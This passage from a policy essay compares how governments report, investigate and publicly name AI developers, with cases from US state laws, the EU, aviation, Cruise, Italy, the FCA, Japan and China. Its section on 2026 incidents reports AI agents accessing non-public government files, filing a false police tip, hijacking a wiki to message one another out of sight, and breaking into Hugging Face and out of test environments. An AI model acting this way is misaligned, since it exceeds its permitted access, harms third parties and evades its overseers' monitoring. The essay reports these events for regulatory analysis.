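The yearly totals may also be very small, because the state laws cover so few incidents. California and Illinois define a "critical safety incident" in the same way, and New York adopted some of California's key definitions, according to the law-firm summary *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The definition covers theft of a model's weights, tampering with them, or loss of control of a model, if the result is death or injury. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, which is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. A model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring counts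 only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows that catastrophe has become materially more likely. An agent that breaks into a government website and hurts nobody would usually not meet the definition.

The EU's rules go further. *Article 55* of the AI Act, as published by artificialintelligenceact.eu, sets no reporting deadline in days. The voluntary *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) gives signatories two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. Each deadline runs from when the developer learns that its model was involved. The developer must then send updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

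The code also requires much more detailed reports than the states do. The states ask for the date, the reason the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved the company's internal use of a model. The code requires the chain of events, a root cause analysis, and any related pattern of near misses. Officials need that detail to reach a sound finding, but it's also what a company would least want published. The AI Act requires officials to keep such information confidential, and the Commission has made clear that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes.

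Illinois comes closest to publishing findings about named companies. From 2028, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires each large frontier developer to hire an independent auditor every year and publish a redacted copy of the audit within 30 days of receiving it. The auditor must say whether the company substantially complied with its safety duties, which include following its own published plan for handling incidents. The public could therefore learn that a named company had not followed its plan, although the incident reports themselves would stay secret.

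### Crash reports with company names

US regulators treat self-driving cars differently. Since 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems and driver-assistance systems such as Tesla's Autopilot, and it posts the data online under each company's name. Companies originally had one day to report the most serious crashes, and since June 2025 they have had five.

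The first release, in June 2022, showed how such data can mislead. Tesla accounted for 273 of the 392 driver-assistance crashes, but it had far more of these cars on the road than most of its rivals. Its cars also sent crash data to the company automatically, while some manufacturers might hear of a crash only if a customer complained. NHTSA warned that it had not adjusted the figures for miles driven or for these differences. Published counts of AI incidents would have the same flaw, since a developer that monitored its agents closely would find more misconduct than one that hardly looked.

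Companies still report crashes even though their names are published, because the law requires them to, but publishing names has given them a reason to tell the public less. They can ask NHTSA to withhold some details as confidential business information. For years Tesla did this with the written description of each crash, so readers could see the company's name but not what had happened. NHTSA still got the full description. Late reports are a bigger problem for the regulator, and in August 2025 it opened an inquiry into Tesla reports that had arrived months after the crashes. Tesla blamed a fault in its data collection.

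### Aviation's confidential reports

Aviation has an older system that protects the person who reports. In December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early on its approach to Dulles airport, near Washington, and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA's pilots.

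The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting programme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. A year later the FAA handed the programme to NASA, which has no power over pilots. NASA removes names and other identifying details from each report before adding it to a public database. The FAA may not use the reports to punish anyone, except for accidents or crimes. If the FAA learns of an accidental violation from another source, a pilot who reported the violation to NASA within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension, although the FAA may still put it on record. NASA now receives roughly 100,000 reports a year.

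Denmark went further in 2001, when it made reporting compulsory for air traffic controllers and promised them confidentiality and freedom from punishment. Reports from controllers rose from about 15 in the previous year to about 980 in the first year of the new system. Denmark changed several things at once, so the increase can't be attributed to confidentiality alone.

Both systems mainly protect individuals, who risk their careers by admitting a mistake, whereas a frontier developer is a company with lawyers and a press office. NASA can also keep a pilot anonymous among hundreds of thousands of others, but a de-identified report about an AI agent with unusual abilities might fit only two or three developers.

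When a plane crashes, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates and publishes its findings, naming the airline and the manufacturer, but federal law keeps the board's conclusions out of lawsuits for damages. Pilots report near misses confidentially, and they have kept doing so even though crash findings are public.

### What Cruise told its regulators

The case of Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, is harder because Cruise and its regulator disagreed about what the company had disclosed. On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. It hit her too, stopped, and then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. The next day Cruise met officials from California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) and played them a video.

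On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits and announced that the company had misrepresented safety information. The DMV said the video it saw ended before the dragging, which it learned about from another agency. Cruise replied that it had shown the whole video.

Quinn Emanuel, a law firm Cruise hired to investigate, concluded in January 2024 that staff had tried to play the full video to several agencies, but that internet trouble had probably kept some officials from seeing it clearly. Staff had not mentioned the dragging aloud because they expected officials to see it in the video. The lawyers found no proof that Cruise had meant to deceive anyone, but they found that its leaders had left out other important facts because they were fixated on correcting press reports that blamed their car for the crash instead of the human driver.

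Fear of bad publicity seems to have made Cruise tell its regulators less, but the company fared badly anyway. It later paid $1.5 million to NHTSA over incomplete crash reports, $500,000 in a federal criminal case over a false report and $112,500 to California's utilities regulator. These payments, about $2.1 million in total, were trivial compared with its other losses. Within three months of the crash, Cruise had lost its permits, its chief executive and about a quarter of its staff. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

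The DMV was entitled to warn the public about a car that had dragged someone, regardless of what Cruise had said about it. Accusing Cruise of misrepresentation was riskier, because the DMV then had to show what its own officials had seen in a meeting. A written description, filed with a copy of the video, would have settled most of the dispute. The state AI laws' "short and plain statement" creates a written record, but a developer could leave out a detail as important as the dragging. California forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith, and a court might have to decide whether an omission breaks that rule or falls under the exception.

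### The agent incidents of 2026

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching Australian healthcare costs got into parts of a government website for Medicare statistics. The government later revealed that the agent had accessed both public and non-public files, as Coker (2026) reported in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*. OpenAI acknowledged that its model had accessed aggregate statistics and internal file names. Neither OpenAI nor the government had evidence that it had accessed patients' records.

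Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the incident a hack and said that OpenAI had taken "way too long" to reveal it (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*). The delay was 84 days, according to Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026). Albanese also said that the agent had written files to an internal server, which OpenAI's published account did not confirm. He had in effect announced an incident finding about a named company while forensic investigators were still looking into the claim.

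Emails and texts described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) pointed to delays in Canberra, so OpenAI may not have been the only slow party.

Anthropic's best-known incident of this kind was much smaller. On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was generating and carrying out example tasks on randomly selected webpages, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (2026). On a Philadelphia police page, it used the form to submit a false tip about an unsolved murder. A spam filter kept the tip from reaching detectives, as Police1's *AI model submits false tip on Philadelphia Police unsolved homicide case* (2026) reported. Anthropic told the police on 7 October, 81 days after the event, and planned to publish a report, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide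 tip"* (2026). The police publicly criticised the delay and pointed out that such cases involve grieving families.

Neither incident seems to meet California's definition of a critical safety incident, so SB 53 probably set no reporting deadline for either company. When a deadline does apply, it runs from the day the developer discovers the incident. The delays of 84 and 81 days are counted from the event itself, so they could include weeks when nobody at the company had noticed it.

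In another incident, outside researchers found that OpenAI agents had taken over a dormant German-language wiki for two months and written about 18,000 posts there, using it to pass messages to one another. OpenAI confirmed this on 5 September. TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* reports that the company later filed an incident report with the European Commission, whose spokesperson confirmed the filing but would not say when it had arrived. The public therefore learned that OpenAI had filed a report, but not whether it filed on time.

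TNW also pointed out two gaps in the EU's rules. Misbehaviour that causes no measurable harm has no obvious reporting deadline, and the AI Act's reporting duty starts only when a developer puts a model on the market. OpenAI said an unreleased research model was chiefly responsible for another incident, in which its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The code is broader than the Act here because its signatories, including OpenAI, promise to track serious incidents throughout a model's life.

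### The chilling argument

A chilling effect is a fall in lawful and useful conduct caused by fear of the consequences. The argument that naming developers would chill incident reporting has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Regulators depend on what developers tell them.
2. Naming developers raises the cost of telling.
3. Developers can lawfully tell less.
4. Therefore, if regulators name developers, they will learn less.

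Regulators depend on developers to learn about some incidents, but they can learn about others from outsiders or employees. Outside researchers found the wiki, and an agent that enters someone else's computer may leave traces there. The state laws let members of the public report incidents. Employees can report too, and developers who sign the EU code promise not to retaliate against staff who take well-founded concerns to the authorities. But outsiders are unlikely to notice an agent that deceives its developer on an internal network, and the Philadelphia police would probably not have traced one piece of spam to Anthropic.

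Whether naming makes silence more attractive depends on what happens to companies that hide things. Let *c* be what a company loses if it reports an incident and the regulator names it. Let *q* be the chance that the incident comes out anyway if the company stays silent, and *s* the extra loss if people then learn that it hid the incident. A company that cares only about money will report when

*c* < *q*(*c* + *s*).

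Suppose being named costs a developer $20 million. If a hidden incident has a 50% chance of coming out, the extra loss for hiding it has to exceed $20 million before reporting becomes cheaper. If the chance is 10%, the extra loss has to exceed $180 million.

Fines under the state laws are far below that. The California Legislature cut SB 53's maximum penalty to $1 million while amending the bill. New York's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation, and Illinois allows the same, with up to $3 million for each later violation, according to Carahsoft's *IL AI Safety Measures Act*. The EU can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of $10 billion, 3% is $300 million. If the Commission imposed that maximum, it would be enough even at a one-in-ten chance of exposure. For Cruise, most of the extra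 loss came from losing its permits and its regulators' trust.

If the regulator keeps the company's name confidential, the only downsides of reporting an incident are the staff time it takes and the risk of a leak, so a fairly small fine may be enough to get companies to report. The confidentiality in the state laws therefore partly makes up for their low penalties. States can still shame companies that conceal incidents, because an attorney general who sues a developer for failing to report will have to name it in court.

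Companies may also gain from reporting incidents. In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) proposed a system in which developers would report incidents, including near misses, to government, independent experts and one another. Only developers that contributed reports would receive them. Commercially sensitive details of how a company builds its models would go to the government alone. A system like this could have helped TWA's pilots in 1974. The proposed system would not inform customers, though, because the reports would not be public.

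Even where reporting is compulsory, developers can lawfully disclose less by reading the definition of an incident narrowly, keeping descriptions short, or looking less hard for incidents. California's deadline runs from the discovery of an incident, so a company that monitors its agents poorly will discover fewer incidents and face fewer reporting deadlines. Punishing concealment does not help with this, because a company cannot conceal incidents it has not discovered. Auditors could help if they checked how well a company monitors its agents as well as whether it reports what it finds.

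The events of 2026 provide a little evidence that public criticism does not make developers report less. Albanese criticised OpenAI on 24 September. Thirteen days later, Anthropic told the Philadelphia police about a false tip that the police would probably never have traced. If the criticism had frightened developers into silence, Anthropic would probably have kept quiet about this incident. But Anthropic may have decided to come forward before Albanese spoke, and nobody outside the companies knows how many other incidents they did not report.

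What officials criticise also affects how promptly companies report. A company that hears officials complain about an 84-day delay can avoid the same complaint by reporting sooner. But reporting sooner might not stop a prime minister from calling the incident a hack. Officials who want prompt reports would do better to criticise lateness harshly and describe the incident in neutral terms until they have investigated it.

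The argument that naming makes developers report less is therefore weakest for serious harm that the law requires them to report and that victims are likely to notice anyway. It is much stronger for near misses and internal misconduct, which outsiders rarely see and most of these laws do not clearly cover. Aviation rules make roughly the same distinction.

### Testers who need an invitation

The argument is strongest for voluntary testing, because a developer that dislikes the publicity can stop inviting the testers. CAISI, UK AISI and private evaluators can test an unreleased model only if its developer cooperates.

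Some developers have begun to let evaluators work inside the company. In March 2026, one staff member from METR, a nonprofit evaluator, spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents, and found several previously unknown weaknesses. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face break-in. They could not query the model involved, and there was so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to unreliable AI agents. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes both visits and notes that the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have since promised to host more.

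Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that developers may worry about evaluators uncovering something embarrassing or legally dangerous, but still want evaluators to publish detailed reports at least every quarter. The developer would see each report first and could redact sensitive information, but not a finding that merely made it look bad. The evaluators would keep editorial control and tell readers if a redaction affected the conclusions. These terms won't satisfy a company that is mainly worried about its reputation, because they protect only its secrets.

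De-identifying the reports would be gentler than naming developers, and UK AISI did something similar in 2024 when it referred to models by colours instead of their names. De-identification would hardly work for a visit to a company's offices, since the company has usually announced the visit.

Letting developers block publication would reassure them most, but it would badly mislead the public. Suppose evaluators write 20 reports, 8 of them unfavourable, and developers block 6 of those 8. The public sees 14 reports, 2 of them unfavourable, so the failure rate looks like 14% when it is really 40%. The evaluators and developers would still have all the findings, and so would the government if the evaluators could send it the blocked reports. Publishing the number of blocked reports would at least let readers know that the published ones were a flattering selection.

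Testers' access to models depends on more than developers' fear of publicity. In September 2026 the US government asked labs to take their models to American testers before UK AISI. If UK AISI now sees fewer models before release, or sees them later, the cause may be that request rather than its willingness to publish. The public could still learn less as a result, because developers' documents have revealed more of UK AISI's findings than of CAISI's.

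## Accusations, investigations and notices of noncompliance

An incident finding comes at the end of an inquiry, but governments often name a company much earlier, when they open an investigation or make an untested accusation. Courts sometimes overturn the result years later. Findings, investigations and accusations look much alike to someone skimming the news.

### How much each statement establishes

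This table puts official statements roughly in order of how much the government has established.

| Statement | What readers tend to infer | What the government has shown |
|---|---|---|
| Opened investigation | The company probably did something wrong | Officials saw a reason to look |
| Accusation without a proceeding | The government has proof | Officials believe the accusation, but nobody independent has tested it |
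| Preliminary finding | The company is guilty and the penalty is a formality | Investigators think they have a case, which the company has yet to answer |
| Settlement without admission | The company has confessed | The company preferred the agreed terms to a fight |
| Final decision | The matter is closed | The agency heard the company and found a breach, though a court may disagree |
| Decision overturned on appeal | The company was innocent all along, if readers hear about the appeal at all | The decision no longer stands, but some of the facts behind it may |

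A detailed accusation can rest on better evidence than a weak preliminary finding, but if the company never gets a hearing, outsiders can hardly tell. The middle column is a judgement about ordinary readers, not a measured result. That judgement fits the FTC's experience in the 1970s, when newspapers mostly ignored its notice that a complaint was not a ruling.

Settlements are especially easy to misread. A company may settle because it is guilty or because a lawsuit would cost more than the terms on offer. In September 2024 the Texas attorney general announced a settlement with Pieces Technologies, which sells AI that summarises hospital patients' records. The state had alleged that Pieces made false claims about how rarely its software produces made-up information. Pieces denied wrongdoing, paid no fine and agreed to disclose more about its products' accuracy. For decades the US Securities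 and Exchange Commission was stricter, settling only with those who promised not to deny its allegations in public, so people heard the government's accusation without a response from the accused.

### Italy's fine on OpenAI

Italy's investigation of ChatGPT went through nearly all of these stages. At the end of March 2023 the Garante, the country's data protection authority, opened the investigation and temporarily blocked ChatGPT. OpenAI restored the service about four weeks later, after adding privacy notices and a check on users' ages. In January 2024 the Garante notified OpenAI of its preliminary view that the company had broken EU data protection law, and gave it 30 days to respond.

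The Garante issued its final decision in December 2024 and fined OpenAI €15 million. It found that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on personal data without first identifying an adequate legal basis, had not told people enough about how it used their data, had failed to notify the Garante of a data breach and had no adequate way to keep out young children. It also ordered OpenAI to run a six-month publicity campaign in the Italian media about how ChatGPT collects and uses data. OpenAI appealed, calling the fine disproportionate because it was nearly 20 times the company's Italian revenue for the period.

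A court in Rome suspended Italy's fine against OpenAI in March 2025 and annulled it a year later. By then three years had passed since the Garante first blocked ChatGPT, and people who had read about the fine in 2024 had little reason to check whether it still stood. The annulment doesn't by itself mean that OpenAI trained ChatGPT lawfully, because courts also annul decisions over missed deadlines, lack of jurisdiction or poor reasoning.

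### The FCA's attempt to name firms earlier

Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates banks and investment firms, spent a year trying to name firms at the start of an investigation. Its existing policy was to announce investigations only in exceptional circumstances. On 27 February 2024 it proposed to announce them whenever it judged that doing so was in the public interest. A firm would usually get no more than one business day's notice, and the FCA's list of factors to consider did not include harm to the firm.

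The main objection was that about two-thirds of the FCA's investigations ended without any action. If the FCA had named 30 typical firms under investigation, it would have taken no action against about 20 of them. If each announcement cost a firm £5 million in lost business, those 20 firms would have lost £100 million in total.

The two-thirds figure probably overstates the problem. The FCA meant to name only some of the firms it investigated, and might have chosen the stronger cases. An investigation that ends without action also doesn't prove that the firm behaved well, since the FCA may have lacked the evidence to act.

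It would also be reasonable for customers to worry about an investigation. Suppose that one firm in 50 would deserve a penalty if somebody looked closely, and that one in three firms under investigation gets one. News of an investigation would then make a penalty about 17 times as likely. But the firm would still have a two-in-three chance of escaping a penalty, and a customer who moves their money elsewhere withdraws all of it, not just the third that would match the risk.

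Industry groups objected strongly, and Jeremy Hunt, then Chancellor, said publicly that he hoped the FCA would reconsider. In November 2024 the FCA proposed a milder version. It would consider the harm to the firm and give the firm ten business days to make its case, and then two more days' notice if the FCA still decided to publish.

This did not satisfy the House of Lords Financial Services Regulation Committee. In its February 2025 report, *Naming and shaming: how not to regulate*, the committee criticised the FCA for consulting badly and for failing to make a convincing case that the benefits would outweigh the damage to firms that had done nothing wrong.

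The FCA dropped the most controversial part of its plan on 12 March 2025, citing a lack of consensus, and kept the exceptional circumstances test. It kept three other parts of the plan. It would confirm an investigation that someone else, such as the firm itself, had already made public. It would warn consumers about suspected unlawful activity by firms operating outside its authorisation, and publish more about its investigations without naming anyone.

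Some people thought the FCA had retreated too far, and they had a reasonable case. Investigations can take years, and customers who don't know about them keep handing over their savings. Announcing an investigation can also prompt witnesses and whistleblowers to come forward. Other British regulators, such as the Competition and Markets Authority, routinely name companies when they open a case. The November version had also addressed the worst complaints about the original, and the firms that might be named will probably never reach a consensus.

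British regulators have already named AI companies when opening investigations. In January 2026, people were using Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to produce sexualised images of real people, including children, and posting them on Musk's social network X. Ofcom, the communications regulator, announced an investigation of X on 12 January. The Information Commissioner's Office opened investigations of X and xAI on 3 February over Grok's use of personal data, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Information Commissioner's Office opened formal investigations into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026).

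These announcements were easier to defend than most of those the FCA had in mind. The images were already public, so the companies were under suspicion before the regulators named them. The regulators still had to establish whether the companies had broken the law.

### Japan's law without fines

Japan's government hoped that publicity could partly replace fines. In January 2025, The Japan Times reported, officials described a planned AI bill that would let the government investigate malicious uses of AI that existing laws could not deal with. The government would then give guidance to the businesses responsible and announce their names. The bill would have no penalties, because the government thought penalties would undermine businesses.

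The AI Promotion Act, which Japan's parliament passed on 28 May 2025, does not mention a power to announce names. Article 16 (Japanese Law Translation, *人工知能関連技術の研究開発及び活用の推進に関する法律*, 2025) requires the government to analyse cases in which wrongful or inappropriate uses of AI have infringed people's rights. Based on its findings, the government must give businesses and others guidance, advice and information, "or take other necessary measures". Naming a company would have to be one of these other measures. When officials were drafting the bill, their examples included alerts about cases that might infringe people's rights and reviews of existing rules. An alert could name a company, but the officials did not mention this.

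Clifford Chance's *Japan's Inaugural AI Regulations* (2025), a law-firm briefing on the bill, cited reports in Nikkei and elsewhere as its source for the naming power and warned that the bill's text left the extent of the government's authority unclear. The firm expected the government to publish criteria later, perhaps as guidelines. Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding Japan's AI Promotion Act* also relied on news reports for the power, but suggested that it could still be a strong deterrent because Japanese businesses care so much about their reputations. It is less clear that naming would deter an American AI company.

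Both analyses treat businesses' duty to cooperate with the government as a duty to make reasonable efforts, but the Act's wording is stricter. Research institutes and citizens are to "endeavor" to cooperate, while businesses "must cooperate" under Article 7. A breach carries no penalty, but the stricter wording could matter for naming, because the government could truthfully announce that a company had failed in a legal duty, rather than merely that it had fallen short of a minister's expectations.

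The Yomiuri newspaper's editorial *AI Bill* (The Japan News, 2025) questioned whether developers would follow guidance that nobody could enforce. Some members of the governing party had wanted penalties too.

### The Grok request and what followed

The Grok images gave Japan an early chance to use the Act. On 16 January 2026 Kimi Onoda, the minister for AI strategy, said the Cabinet Office had asked X Corp to make improvements immediately. According to Kaneko's *Japan probing Musk's Grok AI service over inappropriate images*, X had not replied, and Onoda promised to examine every option, including legal measures, if the situation did not improve. The government also asked X to report how it planned to deal with the problem and might issue guidance based on the AI law, according to Bernama's *Japan Calls on X to Take Measures Against AI-Generated Sexualised Images* (2026). xAI had announced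 restrictions on editing pictures of real people on 14 January.

Officials originally described a sequence of investigation, guidance and then naming. In X's case, the minister named the company first, while making an informal request, and left formal guidance as a later option. This probably did X no harm, since it was already in headlines around the world. A lesser-known company would have more reason to complain, because a minister who publicly asks it for improvements implies that it has done something wrong before anyone has investigated. OpenAI had received a similar request in 2025, over videos made with its Sora generator that closely resembled Japanese anime.

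Japan does not appear to have followed the request with formal guidance to X under Article 16, or to have formally named any company under the Act by early December 2026. In July, the Cabinet Office's *Japan's Second Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2026) discussed recent cases of possible infringements of portrait rights, voice recordings and copyright, but only in general terms.

Japan does name large technology companies under other laws. On 24 July 2026 the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications named five entities, including Google and X Corp, for violating a duty to publish information under a law on online platforms (*Recommendations, etc. Concerning Violations of the Publication Obligations Stipulated in Article 28*, 2026). The ministry could issue a proper notice of noncompliance because it could identify the article that each company had breached, whereas the AI Promotion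 Act has almost no specific rules for a company to break.

Japan's government now wants to add penalties to its AI law. In October 2026 it convened a working group, whose members complained that Article 16's arrangements for gathering information worked only partly. They also pointed out that the article applies only after an infringement and is not meant to punish, according to 日本時事新聞's *AI法見直し、高性能AIに安全確保の義務と罰則付き命令を検討 政府の作業部会が素案* (2026). A draft that officials showed the group on 11 November would require companies whose AI exceeded a certain level of capability to take safety measures against specified risks and report to the government. The government could issue recommendations and then orders, and companies that disobeyed an order would face a penalty.

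A government panel outlined the bill on 27 November, apparently with OpenAI and Anthropic in mind, according to Jiji Press's *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties* (2026). Faisal's *Japan Gives Its AI Law Teeth* (2026) reports that companies could face fines of up to ¥100 million (about $628,000) and individuals up to a year in prison.

OpenAI or Google would hardly notice a fine of that size, so bad publicity might remain the bigger threat even under the new law. But the government would have a fairer basis for naming a company, since it could point to a duty, a recommendation and an order that the company had disobeyed. The working group also discussed how to enforce the rules against foreign companies, because otherwise most of the burden would fall on Japanese ones. X's failure to reply in January shows why the group was worried.

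### China's lists of apps

Chinese regulators publish notices of noncompliance in bulk. Since 2019 the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology has regularly listed apps that violate users' rights. It typically gives developers a deadline to fix the problem and then names those that miss it. If they also miss the next deadline, the ministry can have their apps removed from app stores.

On 20 May 2025, a cybersecurity centre under China's Ministry of Public Security named 35 apps for unlawfully collecting personal information, including the AI assistants Qingyan, from Z.ai, and Kimi, from Moonshot. According to the centre, version 2.9.6 of Qingyan collected more personal information than users had authorised, and version 2.0.8 of Kimi collected it at a frequency not directly related to the app's functions.

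Each entry gave the version, the app store and the fault, so users could check whether they had the same copy. But the centre did not publish its measurements or the companies' replies, so people had to trust its results. Someone who heard only that Kimi was on an official list of illegal data collectors might imagine something much worse than collecting data too often. However, appearing on a list of 35 apps is less embarrassing than being named alone.

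### Accusing six companies of distillation

On 8 September 2026, the US government made a much more serious accusation against some of the same companies. Three of its security agencies issued an advisory accusing six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, as TNW reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*.

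Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. It is a common technique and not in itself illegal, although OpenAI and Anthropic have terms that restrict customers from using it to build competing products. Most readers of the advisory would infer that the six companies had stolen something. To justify that, somebody would have to show three things:

1. The accounts that questioned the American models belonged to the Chinese companies or worked for them.
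2. The companies trained their models on the answers.
3. Doing so broke a contract or a law.

American developers can find evidence of coordinated querying in their own logs, such as thousands of accounts that share a payment method or ask nearly identical questions. It is harder to prove that the accused company trained a model on the answers, because the training happens inside that company. A Chinese model that sounds like Claude may have been trained on answers from Claude that other people had posted online. Whether the accused company breached the developer's terms depends on their wording and on which country's courts would enforce them.

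Anthropic had made a similar accusation in February 2026. It blamed DeepSeek, Moonshot and another Chinese company, MiniMax, for about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Specific figures like these give the accused something to dispute, although these came from a competitor with an obvious interest in the matter.

An advisory does not start a case, so the six companies got no hearing at which to challenge the evidence, and no judge will rule on it unless somebody sues. Chinese officials had reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique in talks that July. In Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026), an unnamed American official said Washington sees distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones, while two people familiar with Chinese developers considered it one factor among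 several.

The agencies had a legitimate reason to publish the warning signs, since developers who know them can look for them, but they could have done this without naming the companies. Naming them makes more sense as a way to pressure the companies and discourage others from dealing with them, and for that the agencies needed stronger public evidence. DeepSeek and Moonshot also had poor security results from CAISI. Weak safeguards in a model are not evidence that its developer copied anyone, but readers could easily combine the security results with the copying accusations into a general impression that the companies are untrustworthy.

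### An order without published evidence

A government can impose serious restrictions on a company without proving anything in public. The Commerce Department's export controls forced Anthropic to withdraw Mythos and Fable on 12 June 2026, but the department published no evidence that the models were dangerous or that the company had done anything wrong. Anthropic restored the models on 1 July.

An order like this amounts to an accusation, but the public has to guess what the accusation is. Customers could have inferred that the models were unsafe or that Anthropic had broken export rules. They could also have inferred that the administration was acting on a grudge, since the Pentagon had designated the company a supply-chain risk earlier in the year. Losing its best products for 19 days probably harmed Anthropic more than a critical press release would have.

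The end of the restriction did not show whether officials had accepted a fix, changed their minds or discovered a mistake, and each of these would reflect differently on the company. Anthropic could hardly ask for a retraction, because the government had published no claim to retract.

Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argued that the government was licensing models in practice, although the executive order behind its voluntary testing framework disclaimed any licensing requirement. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. If the government licensed models openly, it would normally at least give a refused company reasons and a way to appeal.

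Officials sometimes need to act before they can explain why. If they learned that a model could help people attack power stations, waiting for a hearing would be reckless, and they could not publish the details. They could still name the general type of risk and the legal basis for their order, then publish a fuller explanation once the danger had passed.

### The European investigations

On 4 December 2026 Bloomberg reported that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month, and Reuters relayed the story. Neither company had reached the first row of the table at that point. The Commission had reportedly asked both by mid-October how they contained and tested their models, but those questions did not open a case.

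Both companies had already disclosed that their agents got out of test environments and hacked other organisations, so the basic facts are unusually clear. The law is much less clear, because the AI Act has an exemption for research and some lawyers argue that it covers this kind of testing. A reader of the news can therefore infer that the hacking happened, but would only be guessing that the companies broke the Act.

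When the Commission opens an investigation, it usually says that this does not prejudge the outcome, in keeping with the presumption of innocence in EU law. A leak lacks that caution, and the companies cannot respond properly to a case they have not seen. If the Commission does go ahead, it could reduce the damage by specifying which incidents and duties it is investigating, and by stating that it does not fault the companies for disclosing the break-ins.

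### No breach of a state frontier law so far

No US state appears to have publicly named a developer for breaching a frontier AI law by early December 2026, but only California's SB 53 was in force by then.

The closest thing to such a notice came from the Midas Project, a private watchdog, which in February 2026 accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's own safety framework required. OpenAI disputed that interpretation of its framework. California's attorney general, who enforces the law, does not seem to have endorsed the accusation publicly. The dispute shows how hard it may be to establish a breach of these laws, which largely hold companies to promises they wrote themselves. If a promise is vague, the state has to settle what it meant before announcing that the company broke it.

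State officials have been quicker to name AI companies under other laws. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sent xAI a cease-and-desist letter over Grok's sexualised images in January 2026. His office was still investigating the company in mid-February, according to Reuters' *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026). Arizona's attorney general, Kris Mayes, was looking into similar reports, according to The State AG Report.

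A cease-and-desist letter demands that the recipient stop conduct the sender considers illegal, so by sending one to xAI, Bonta accused the company before his office had finished investigating it. That was reasonable because the images were public, the harm was continuing, and xAI could block the images without much loss to legitimate users. Accusing a developer in the same way over its internal safety practices would be much riskier, because officials cannot see those practices for themselves and could easily misunderstand them.

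## Whether naming changes what companies do

An official accusation can hurt a company without making its products safer. For naming to change what a company does, people who matter to the company, such as customers, staff or investors, have to learn of the finding, believe it, care about it and be able to act on it. The company has to expect to lose more than the fault would cost to fix. It then has to fix the fault rather than find a cheaper way to improve its published score. Strong evidence that one of these steps happens is little evidence that the others do.

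### When fixing the fault is cheaper

Cartwright's condition for deterrence also works for naming, with slightly different terms. Let *p* be the chance that the government names a company if it leaves a fault alone, *L* the company's loss if that happens, and *C* the cost of fixing the fault. A company that cares only about money fixes the fault when

*p* × *L* > *C*.

The size of *L* depends on the audience. Suppose that a developer earns $2 billion a year and that 30% of its customers, measured by revenue, hear about a bad finding. Half of those believe it, 40% of the believers want to leave, and a quarter of those who want to leave can switch to another product. The developer then loses 1.5% of its revenue:

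$2 billion × 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.25 = $30 million.

If the chance of being named is 25%, the expected loss is $7.5 million. The developer will pay for a $5 million fix but not a $10 million one. If only 5% of the customers who want to leave can switch, *L* falls to $6 million and the expected loss to $1.5 million, so neither fix is worth the money.

This assumes that a company that fixes the fault escapes being named. If it still has a chance *p*′ of being named, the condition becomes

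(*p* − *p*′) × *L* > *C*.

If the developer in the example still has a 15% chance of being named after the repair, the repair saves it only $3 million and is no longer worth the $5 million it costs. An agency that published harsh reports about every Chinese model, however safe, would give Chinese developers little reason to improve. CAISI was therefore right, for deterrence as well as fairness, to report that GLM-5.2 had resisted hijacking.

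### Whether people hear about it and can act

Restaurant grades are about as easy to notice and use as a government finding can be. In 1998 Los Angeles County introduced hygiene grades that restaurants display in their windows. Jin and Leslie, in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003), found that inspection scores then rose and that customers began to respond to differences in hygiene. According to the Transparency Policy Project's account of the study, restaurants with an A gained 5.7% in revenue, other things being equal, while those with a C lost 1%. The share of restaurants with an A grew from 58% in 1998 to 83% by 2003.

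A business that has built its software around one AI model may need months to move to another, whereas a diner who sees a C hygiene grade can walk to the restaurant next door. The people who chose the model may also never read a government evaluation.

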